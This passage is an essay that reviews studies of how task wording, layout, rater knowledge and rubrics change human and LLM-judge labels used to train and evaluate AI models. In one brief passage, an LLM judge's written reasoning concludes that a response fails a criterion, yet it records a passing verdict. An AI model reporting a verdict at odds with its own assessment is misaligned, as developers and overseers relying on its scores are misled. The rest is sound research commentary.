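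The setting implied by the rule is unlikely to explain the result alone, even though a dog that is large for a small flat might not be large for a farm. Balagopalan and colleagues checked this by giving a third group the feature questions with a sentence about the setting, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's labels still differed significantly from those of the raters who saw the rule. For meals and pets, where the original gap was largest, the added sentence made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it widened the gap, and the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%. Even with the setting described, though, these raters were not deciding whether anyone had broken a rule.

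The team ran two smaller checks to test other explanations. They got similar results when they asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it. Verdicts were also about the same whether raters gave them before or after the questions about features. That counts against the idea that people adjust their answers about features to fit a verdict they have already entered, although raters who have read the rule could still reach a verdict before they answer anything.

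Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters gave the item the benefit of the doubt. Mistakenly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but mistakenly saying that it breaks a rule could harm somebody, so raters may have wanted more evidence before saying yes. In signal detection theory, this would be a stricter criterion, which is a change in what raters report.

This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Suppose 60% of raters call a particular dog large when the question is only about size, and 45% do when they are also shown the rule. If m is the average evidence that the dog is large and k is the raters' threshold, the share who say yes is Φ(m − k). A fall from 60% to 45% means that m − k has dropped from 0.25 to −0.13. This could happen because raters raised their threshold by 0.38 or because the dog seemed 0.38 less large to them. More raters would measure the drop more precisely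 but wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the share who say yes depends only on the difference between m and k.

Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately included vague features, because rules often contain them, and there is no true answer to whether a medium-sized dog is large. If the rule had instead banned dogs over 20 kilograms and the researchers had known each dog's weight, they would have had the second rate needed to calculate d′ and c. Even then, these measures could not have distinguished a stricter threshold from a uniform change in how large the dogs looked.

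The researchers also assigned raters to conditions less strictly than in a randomised trial. They barred workers from doing more than one condition for the same rule, but they released the jobs for each condition in successive batches, so different kinds of people could have picked up different batches. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and gender, but they had those details for only some of the workers.

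The difference carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against verdicts from raters who had seen the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and flagged more items that the raters had let pass. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, training on verdicts instead of feature labels raised a small model's accuracy by about 5.5 points, while moving to a larger model raised it by about 2. The results for comments varied a good deal from run to run. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters who saw the rule, so someone who thought those raters too lenient could prefer a model trained on the feature labels.

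### One screen or two

Kern and colleagues kept the definitions fixed and changed only the layout of the task. They took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection and randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial defining hate speech and offensive language, and could reopen the definitions at any time. A tweet could be labelled as both. Three people labelled each tweet under each layout.

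| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

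Raters applied both labels least often when the two appeared on one screen. They entered about 78 labels per 100 tweets under that layout and between 87 and 91 under the others. Kern and colleagues think the one-screen layout is probably the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that raters may have ticked one box that seemed good enough and moved on, even if they would have said yes to both questions separately. In that case, the layout changed only what raters reported, not how they judged the tweets. Another possibility they raise is that seeing the two categories side by side made raters dwell on the distinction, so that a tweet had to be clearly hateful, and not just offensive, to count as hate speech. Kern and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data, and that they should have included a version with the boxes in the opposite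 order.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which they summarise, doesn't quite fit either explanation. Layout mattered there too, but raters who used one screen marked *more* tweets as offensive (40.0%) than the two groups who used two screens (33.8% and 35.4%). The size and even the direction of layout's effect are therefore hard to predict. Question order had a more consistent effect. In both studies, raters who answered the hate-speech question first marked more tweets as hate speech, by about 7 points in the earlier study and 1.4 points in the later one.

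Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts and found only moderate agreement, especially on hate speech. Some of the differences reflect ordinary disagreement between people. With three raters per tweet, a different group of raters using the same layout would also reverse some majorities, but the experiment had no such group for comparison.

The team then trained a language model, BERT, on the labels from each layout and tested it on tweets labelled under all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right) ranged from 77.2% with the one-screen labels to 80.2% with the best alternative. For hate speech it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and no layout was best on both. The model did not score highest on test labels from the layout it was trained on, as it should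 have if it had learned a different standard from each layout. The choice of test labels clearly affected the scores, though, so a developer who tests on labels from only one layout could misjudge the model.

### Telling raters who is probably speaking

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an older experiment that changed what raters knew about a text's author. The work began with a flaw in existing toxicity detectors, which could mistake African American English for toxic speech. One commercial tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% but gave an equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't take the phrase as toxic. A classifier the team trained on a widely used set of labelled tweets marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive,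 against 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

The researchers suspected that raters were misjudging African American English. They had three separate groups of crowdworkers say whether each of 1,351 tweets offended them personally and whether it could offend anyone. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw an estimate of its dialect and was told to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers were a definite yes on whether the tweet could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. On whether the tweet offended the rater personally, 26.9% of the first group's answers were yes, compared with 23.2% in the dialect group and 18.0% in the race group. Only the prompt about race had a significant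 effect on the average rating for this second question.

A rater who learns that a tweet's author probably speaks African American English may change her label for one of three reasons. She may notice that a word she took for an insult was a greeting. She may have understood the word all along but now think it matters less, given who is using it. Or she may think what she thought before and not want to look prejudiced. Sap and colleagues raise this last possibility themselves, and note that 75% of their workers were white. A rater with that worry would probably be at least as careful about saying that a tweet had offended her personally, yet the dialect information had no significant effect on those answers. This is only weak evidence against the last explanation, because the answers did shift slightly in the same direction. Asking raters what they thought the author meant would have tested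 their understanding more directly.

*The Risk of Racial Bias* remains a standard reference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of bias in moderation systems, cites it as evidence that part of the problem lies in the labelling rather than the text. This reading is reasonable if the extra information helped raters understand the tweets. The experiment showed that the labels changed, but not whether they became more accurate, because nobody had an independent record of which tweets deserved the label.

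### When the researchers know what each choice is worth

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to having a true answer because they set the point values in advance and taught them to their subjects. The subjects learned a simple delivery game by playing it. A vehicle on a grid loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. The subjects then compared pairs of short paths that started from the same square and had the same number of moves.

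Even with the values fixed, there is more than one sensible way to choose. A person could prefer the path that earned more points, which the researchers call its partial return. Or she could prefer the path with less regret, meaning that its moves were closer to the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the moves in the path. V*(s) is the highest total still obtainable from square s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest total obtainable after making move a there. Suppose the destination is six moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for −2 points. Path B goes three moves straight towards the destination, for −3. Path A's partial return is 1 point higher. But after path A the best possible total for the whole trip is 39, while after path B it is still 44, so A has a regret of 5 and B has none. Under the logistic formula that reward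 models use, a person who judges by partial return would pick A about 73% of the time, and one who judges by regret would pick B more than 99% of the time.

An algorithm that learns from choices has to assume that people have one of these habits, and it will infer the wrong values if it assumes the wrong one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to move people towards whichever habit the algorithm assumed. They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate that quantity, or changed only the question.

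| Intervention | People per group (intervention / control) | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 or 43 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
| Changing the question | 9 / 9 | Significant (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

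The subjects who saw the numbers used them without being told to. They may have found the numbers helpful because the calculation is hard to do by eye, or they may have taken them as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

Training in regret did not carry over when people moved to a new game with a spaceship and different values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning another game. These subjects reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because people without training already chose largely by regret.

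The experiment that changed the question is the cleanest test of wording. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. This is a little surprising, because the new questions are quite different from one about general preference, and one might have expected people to simply answer the question they were given.

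The researchers repeated this experiment with ten people per group and a map on which tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit. A good decision could now have a bad result, so they tried to steer people towards judging a path by the prospects it led to by asking, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question didn't significantly shift choices in the intended direction, but it did shift them significantly towards regret. With so many comparisons, one result at the 5% level could be chance. If the effect is real, it suggests that even people who have thought hard about a question can't predict its effect from reading it.

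These p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests compare individual choices, up to 50 from each person, but one person's choices tend to be similar, so comparing many paths doesn't make up for having only nine people.

Of the studies so far, this one is the most informative about weighting. Everyone had learned the same values and could see the same paths, so the question about immediate outcomes probably led people to give the points already earned more weight than the vehicle's final position, rather than helping them see anything new. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly describe their aim as changing how people turn their values into choices, without changing the values. That is easier to accept in a game with fixed scores than for a chatbot's answer, where nobody has told the rater how much to value warmth.

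Choices that fit the algorithm's assumption more closely did not always lead it to learn better rewards. Training people in partial return made their choices fit much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from the control group. The researchers attribute this to a limit of partial return, under which several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. In the spaceship game, training people in regret did not shift their choices, yet the algorithm learned better rewards from them.

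In a revised version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect their results with newer work on language models. They cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025) in which people often changed their answers when they believed they would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The change was mostly in what people reported rather than in what they thought. They also cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and often use that discretion differently, and D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), who treat preference modelling as a branch of survey design.

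### Did the rater have a preference to report?

A rater may also have no settled judgement to report, as suggested by the survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on in their position paper. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Fewer people give them when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, which RLHF tasks often lack.

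With a constructed preference, by contrast, the person does care about the matter but has no settled ranking, and forms one from whatever considerations come to mind. The wording can determine which ones do. For example, people choose differently when a treatment's description gives a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score, which is a problem for developers who treat choices and scores as measures of the same thing.

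Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The datasets were PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they scored how harmful a prompt was. In the main analysis, scores differed by that much in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. When the researchers counted a much wider pool of pairs in an appendix, the PRISM rate was about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

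One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

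The evidence on wording is more limited, coming from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The average scores differed by about 15 points for the reactor prompts, but by about a point or less for the other two pairs, where individual differences largely cancelled out. Whether the prompts are equivalent is also debatable. One pair consists of a question about which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold and a question about where its current chief executive went to college, which are different questions even if both are harmless.

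Swings in individual raters' scores don't cancel out if they go mostly in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with above-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than other raters did. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm. (The abstract presents the 13-point figure as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves of the sample.)

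The new majorities aren't necessarily better. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, adjusted for how much that person's scores varied overall. But prompts on one theme aren't equally harmful, so a careful rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for methods will have more varied scores than one who marks everything on the subject as very harmful. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the more discerning raters along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

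Inconsistency also doesn't show that no preference existed. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a missing attitude and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. They sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the finding that inconsistent scores for greetings are all non-attitudes partly reflects how they defined the categories. A simpler possibility is that the person who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 consistently thought it was perfectly fine but didn't know what number to give it. Inattention could also produce these scores, though the researchers say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

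Consistency doesn't prove a preference either, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will look very reliable. Repeated questions are more informative if the wording varies. Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, whatever the wording. It is reasonable to call that a weak preference, and a reward model would represent it as a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. Now suppose she always picks A when asked which answer is more helpful, and always picks B when asked which she would trust. If the developer asks the first question three times as often, the reward model will learn the same gap, but it will come from the developer's choice of questions.

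## Do rubrics make ratings more accurate, or only more alike?

Developers often judge a rubric by how closely raters agree when they use it. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. But raters may agree because they all spotted the same error in a response or because they all followed the same bad rule, and the agreement score is the same either way.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

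Suppose two raters label answers to health questions as safe or dangerous, and half the answers are dangerous. Without a rubric, each rater is right 70% of the time on both kinds of answer, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

The developer then adds a rubric under which an answer counts as dangerous unless it tells the reader to see a doctor. Suppose this rule correctly classifies 60% of the answers of each kind, and each rater applies it correctly 95% of the time. The raters now agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers, but each is right on only 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%.

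| | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 58% | 90.5% |
| One rater is right | 70% | 59% |
| The majority of seven raters is right | 87% | 60% |

Each rater's d′ has fallen from 1.05 to 0.46. The last row matters most to a developer who collects several ratings per answer. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote, but raters who follow the same rubric all make its mistakes, so adding raters hardly helps. A rubric that gave the correct facts could raise both agreement and accuracy.

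Low agreement limits how accurate raters can be. If two raters give different yes/no verdicts, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + agreement) / 2. At 58% agreement, the limit is 79%. At 90.5%, it is about 95%, but the raters could be well below it, as they are here.

Researchers usually correct agreement for chance with statistics such as Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, κ rises from 0.16 to 0.81, which many developers would take as a sign that the rubric worked.

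### Editing rubrics for LLM judges

Two studies from 2026 measured the effects of editing rubrics, but both gave the edited versions only to LLM judges, language models that score outputs in place of people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human scores from existing datasets with scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the data was student essays on three set tasks. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and other people had scored qualities such as organisation and word choice separately. The rest was 50 instructions with five model outputs each. Three experts had given every output an overall score and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

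The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. It is the number of item pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

For the separate essay scores, Huynh and colleagues added context and three example essays to the rubric, and sent the judge one criterion at a time. With all these changes, GPT-4o agreed with people more on every criterion than when it received the criteria together. For word choice in one task, τ rose from 0.439 to 0.554. If there were no ties, that would mean GPT-4o and people put 78% of pairs in the same order, up from 72%. Llama's results were mixed. On the same task, it agreed with people less on four of the five criteria with all the changes than with the criteria separated but no other changes, and three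 of those drops were statistically significant. More examples didn't reliably help either. When the team cut the examples in the overall rubrics to three, from between 10 and 18, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on two essay tasks and rose on the third.

A rubric that brings a judge closer to people can still leave it wrong if the people are wrong. But agreement with people is a more demanding test than agreement among judges, and Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. They started from the idea that disagreement among judges shows where a rubric is unclear. Five LLM judges from three companies scored a sample of items against each line of a rubric. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the lines on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, the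 same editor rewrote an equal number of other lines. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than an external registry.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had scored from 1 to 5, the clarified rubric raised agreement among the judges (α) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the undisputed lines instead produced almost none of this gain, so the choice of lines mattered. But the judges' agreement with the experts (τ) did not detectably change. The difference was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a somewhat larger loss is still possible.

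On the two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set. On all three datasets, judges' ratings were slightly further from people's ratings with the clarified rubrics than with the control rubrics, but each difference could be due to chance.

Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement shows where a line is ambiguous but not which reading the human raters had in mind. If the editor model picks a different reading, the judges will converge on that one. I expect the same problem with people, since a developer who knows only that raters disagree about "appropriate tone" knows no more than the editor model did. However, three of the five judges belonged to the same model family as the editor, which may have made them unusually likely to read its wording the same way. Human raters might converge less, or keep using their own readings.

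Effects on language models don't always carry over to people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on layout. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together had lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 percentage points, but it raised the share that the models labelled offensive by nearly 3.

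Han and Kim also describe a failure that happened entirely at the report stage. Under one medical criterion, a response passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, received a response consisting only of such questions. In its explanation, it correctly identified them and concluded that the response failed, but it entered a verdict that the response met the criterion. A person could easily make the same mistake with a negatively worded criterion, and clearer wording would then improve the ratings without raters noticing anything more about the responses.

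### Conventions outside the rubric

People can also agree because they share habits that aren't in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such habits in seven public datasets by examining where automated judges disagreed with human ratings. They used three LLM judges and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

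The largest gap was in essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The scale for grammar runs from errors "throughout" at level 1, through "many", "some" and "minimal", to "few or no errors" at level 5, but it doesn't define how many errors count as "some". The trained human raters matched each other's grammar level on 50.4% of essays. The LLM judges and one decision model, Jev, matched the human label on only 0.4% to 19.0%, nearly always because they scored too low. Adding one level to every score Jev gave raised its rate of exact matches across all six qualities on the scale from 13.4% to 50.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned to judge errors by what is usual for learners, while the judges compared the essays with native writing. The judges' version of the rubric described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have contributed.

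In a second case, judges used the same rubric to score how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections that people had already scored. The judges scored replies in the first collection about a level lower than people had, but came much closer to people's scores in the second. People may have compared each reply with the others in its collection. But the collections also differ in other ways. Replies in the second were supposed to draw on a given fact, and the rubric's description of the top level mentions interesting facts.

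In some cases the unwritten habit seems to have made the ratings less accurate. Two of three raters gave the top mark for factual accuracy, "entirely accurate", to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges tested on that example rated it two levels lower. In another dataset, raters had to say whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact. For 18 replies no fact had been supplied, and the majority answered yes each time. They may well have noticed this and entered yes because the form had no better option, in which case a judge that learned to match their answers would be learning how people fill in the form.

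This evidence is exploratory. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the judges' errors, and the judges were given rewritten rubrics, not the raters' original instructions. The researchers compared the two versions only for the learners' essays, so some of the other conventions may have been in the original instructions. The result from the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, is also hard to explain. Decider was given the same descriptions of the essay levels, and one version of it matched the human labels 51.0% of the time across all the qualities, almost exactly as often as the raters matched each other.

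### The halo effect and separate scores

A rater who likes one thing about an answer may score everything else about it too generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. In the paracetamol example, answer A's warm tone could raise its accuracy score even though the rubric has a separate line for accuracy. Suppose a rater thinks A deserves 5 for tone, 5 for completeness and 1 for accuracy, but enters scores halfway between each of these and their average, 3.7. She will enter about 2.3 for accuracy instead of 1, which will make a dangerous answer look mediocre.

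Scores for different qualities can also be correlated because the qualities themselves are. In HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings of assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness. A strong halo effect would produce such a correlation, but so could the fact that wrong answers are less helpful. A developer could separate the two explanations by seeding a flaw, such as changing one number in an answer while leaving the tone alone, and seeing which scores fall.

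The usual remedy is to score one criterion at a time. For LLM judges the effect can be large. When Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the yes/no questions about an output at once, its answers were heavily skewed towards yes, and its τ with the experts was 0.167. Asking each question in a separate request raised τ to 0.464. Separation helped less consistently on the essays. It is also harder with human raters, who can't forget an answer's tone before they score its accuracy. A developer could give each criterion to a different rater, but a warm opening paragraph could still influence all of them.

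Combining separate scores can also go wrong, even if every score is right. In the instruction-following data, the same experts gave both the overall scores and the yes/no answers. Ranking outputs by the share of yes answers gave a τ of only about 0.53 to 0.55 with the experts' overall ranking. Huynh and colleagues point out that a simple share counts every question equally, while an expert may care about some much more than others. With equal weights, an answer that meets nine of ten criteria but fails the tenth by giving a lethal dose would score 90%.

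Separate scores also didn't always make models agree with people more than overall scores did. GPT-4o agreed with the experts more on overall instruction-following (0.536) than on the separate questions, however the team presented them. On the essays, the result depended on the task. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting up a rubric helps when the overall version is very complicated, as it was for the first essay task. But even on that task, Llama agreed with people more on the overall score, so the explanation doesn't fit both models.

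### When analysing reasons makes judgements worse

Splitting a judgement into parts might also change what the rater thinks. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with experts'. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who simply rated the jams.

A second experiment, with 243 students choosing college courses, is closer to the use of a rubric. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons can draw attention to criteria that don't matter much, which then influence the choice. They proposed that evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more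 alike, because most options do well on some attributes and badly on others. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching summary of the jam experiment, similarly attributes that experiment's result to noticeable but irrelevant features.

A good rubric should keep raters from relying on the wrong criteria, because somebody who knows the subject has chosen them. Scoring many criteria could still make answers seem more alike. A rater who scores two answers on ten criteria may give them 7.4 and 7.1, when she would otherwise have judged one good and the other bad. Asking raters to justify each choice in writing makes them more likely to rely on the wrong criteria, since they may choose the answer that is easier to defend.

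A commenter on *Thinking Too Much*, a forum post about the experiments, objected that if the jam experts hadn't analysed their own reasons, it is no surprise that students who did so came to differ from them. On this view, the experiments measured agreement with experts. Whether that is the same as accuracy depends on the subject, because there is a fact about how much paracetamol is safe but there may be none about which jam is best.

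Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) partly accepted the point, writing that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons doesn't prove any harm and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They therefore measured people's later satisfaction with their own choice, which didn't depend on experts. People who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later than people who hadn't. This answers the objection about experts, but it comes from the same line of research and again concerns taste. Neither study tested whether analysing reasons makes people worse at finding errors, and I doubt it would if the reasons led them to check a number.

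### Rubrics as rewards

In the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a rubric could affect training only through the raters' choices. Developers can now turn the rubric itself into the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. In one version of the method an LLM judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward for answer y to prompt x is

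r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are errors to avoid, have a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question has four lines: the correct limit (essential), no dangerous advice (pitfall), a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol (important) and a friendly tone (optional). Answer A recommends an overdose but gives the warning and is friendly, so it earns 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34. Answer B meets only the first two lines and earns 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. If the writer adds five more important lines, all of which A meets and B doesn't, A's reward rises to 0.70 and B's falls to 0.30. Training will then favour A, even if every line is reasonable and every check is correct.

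In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how to weigh the criteria against each other, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a small model on medical prompts, then tested the model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
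|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly improved scores on HealthBench, but HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy checklists. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a better test of accuracy. The relative gain over a judge without a rubric was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

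The team also tested the judges on pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately worsened copy. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better answer, and helped small ones most. Rubrics based on reference answers, which are partly answer keys, worked best, perhaps because they contained facts that the judge lacked. Generic criteria such as "contains correct information" were much less useful for training than criteria written for the particular prompt.

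He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, got an apparently opposite result. They had a language model score answers under different instructions and trained a model on the resulting preferences. The average across five benchmarks was 43.5 when the instructions simply asked for an overall score, 41.2 when they asked for pairwise comparisons with general guidelines and explanations, and 40.3 when detailed guidelines for each task replaced the general ones. He and colleagues suspect that the detailed guidelines narrowed what the scoring model considered. A language model wrote these guidelines too, so the two studies together suggest that detail helps when it adds correct information and can hurt when it doesn't, but they differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

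HealthBench also shows how far experts agree when they apply criteria that other experts have approved. For part of the benchmark, physicians judged whether responses met each of 34 consensus criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to trace the variation in these judgements to its sources. After they accounted for the physician and the criterion, 81.8% of the variation remained. A few unusually strict physicians or badly worded criteria therefore can't explain most of it. Much of the variation seems to depend on the particular case, which a developer can't easily fix by rewriting a general criterion.

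The data can't show why physicians disagree in those cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of them, so a disagreement is usually one against one, with no majority to suggest who is right. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell whether two physicians have a lasting difference of opinion about what counts as adequate advice, or whether one of them misread the response and would give a different verdict the next day. The figures also cover only how physicians apply a criterion. Two physicians who each wrote a rubric for the same conversation might choose different criteria, and a model trained on either rubric would learn that physician's choice.

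## Do category labels change what people see?

A category label is about the shortest guidance a rater can get. Psychologists have long argued about whether a name can change how a thing looks. They have an advantage over AI feedback researchers because they know for certain whether they flashed a letter on a screen.

### Hearing the name of a faint letter

Lupyan and Spivey (2010), in *Making the Invisible Visible*, asked students whether a letter had appeared on a screen. On half of the trials, a faint capital letter flashed for 53 milliseconds before random lines covered the spot. The researchers adjusted the contrast for each person, aiming for a hit rate of about 55%. On half of the trials, people first heard a letter's name, such as "em". If a letter followed, it was the one they had heard. But a letter was no more likely to appear after a name than after silence, so hearing "em" gave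 people no reason to answer "present".

People detected 69% of the letters after hearing the name and 59% without it. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 2.1 with the name and 1.8 without it. A second group saw a preview of the letter instead of hearing its name, and the preview did not improve their detection.

| Cue | Compared with | d′ with the cue | d′ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the letter's name | No cue | 2.1 | 1.8 |
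| Saw the letter | No cue | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Heard the right name (wrong names also possible) | No cue | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| Heard the name | Heard "ready" | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| Heard the name, position of letter varied | Heard "ready" | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| Saw the letter, shorter delay | No cue | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Later experiments addressed the possibilities that the sound simply made people more alert or that people pictured the letter in advance. Hearing the letter's name helped more than hearing the word "ready". After a wrong name, d′ was 1.43, significantly lower than after the right name and not significantly higher than after silence. In the experiment with a fixed position, people with more vivid imagery benefited more. When the letter's position varied, which makes it harder to picture the letter in the right place, that correlation disappeared but the benefit remained.

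The first result is less clear than its d′ values suggest, because false alarms also rose, from 11% to 15%. Calculated from these average rates, d′ rises only from 1.45 to 1.53, while c falls from 0.50 to 0.27. That looks more like a lower threshold than better vision. Lupyan and Spivey instead averaged each person's d′, which is better when people differ a lot, but one response more or less changes d′ considerably for someone with almost no false alarms. Calculating d′ from average rates in the three later experiments with heard names gives gains of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.20, so some rise does seem to remain.

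### Words and hidden pictures

In *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016) hid pictures by using mirrors to show each eye a different image. One eye saw a grid of grey squares that changed ten times a second, and the other saw a picture that slowly faded in. At first people mostly see the flickering grid, so it can take them a while to become aware of the picture. Before each trial, people heard either a word or a burst of noise. When a picture followed a word, the two matched 80% of the time.

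| Pictures and words | d′ after a matching word | d′ after noise | d′ after a mismatching word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey photographs, names of objects | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Coloured discs, names of colours | 4.23 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
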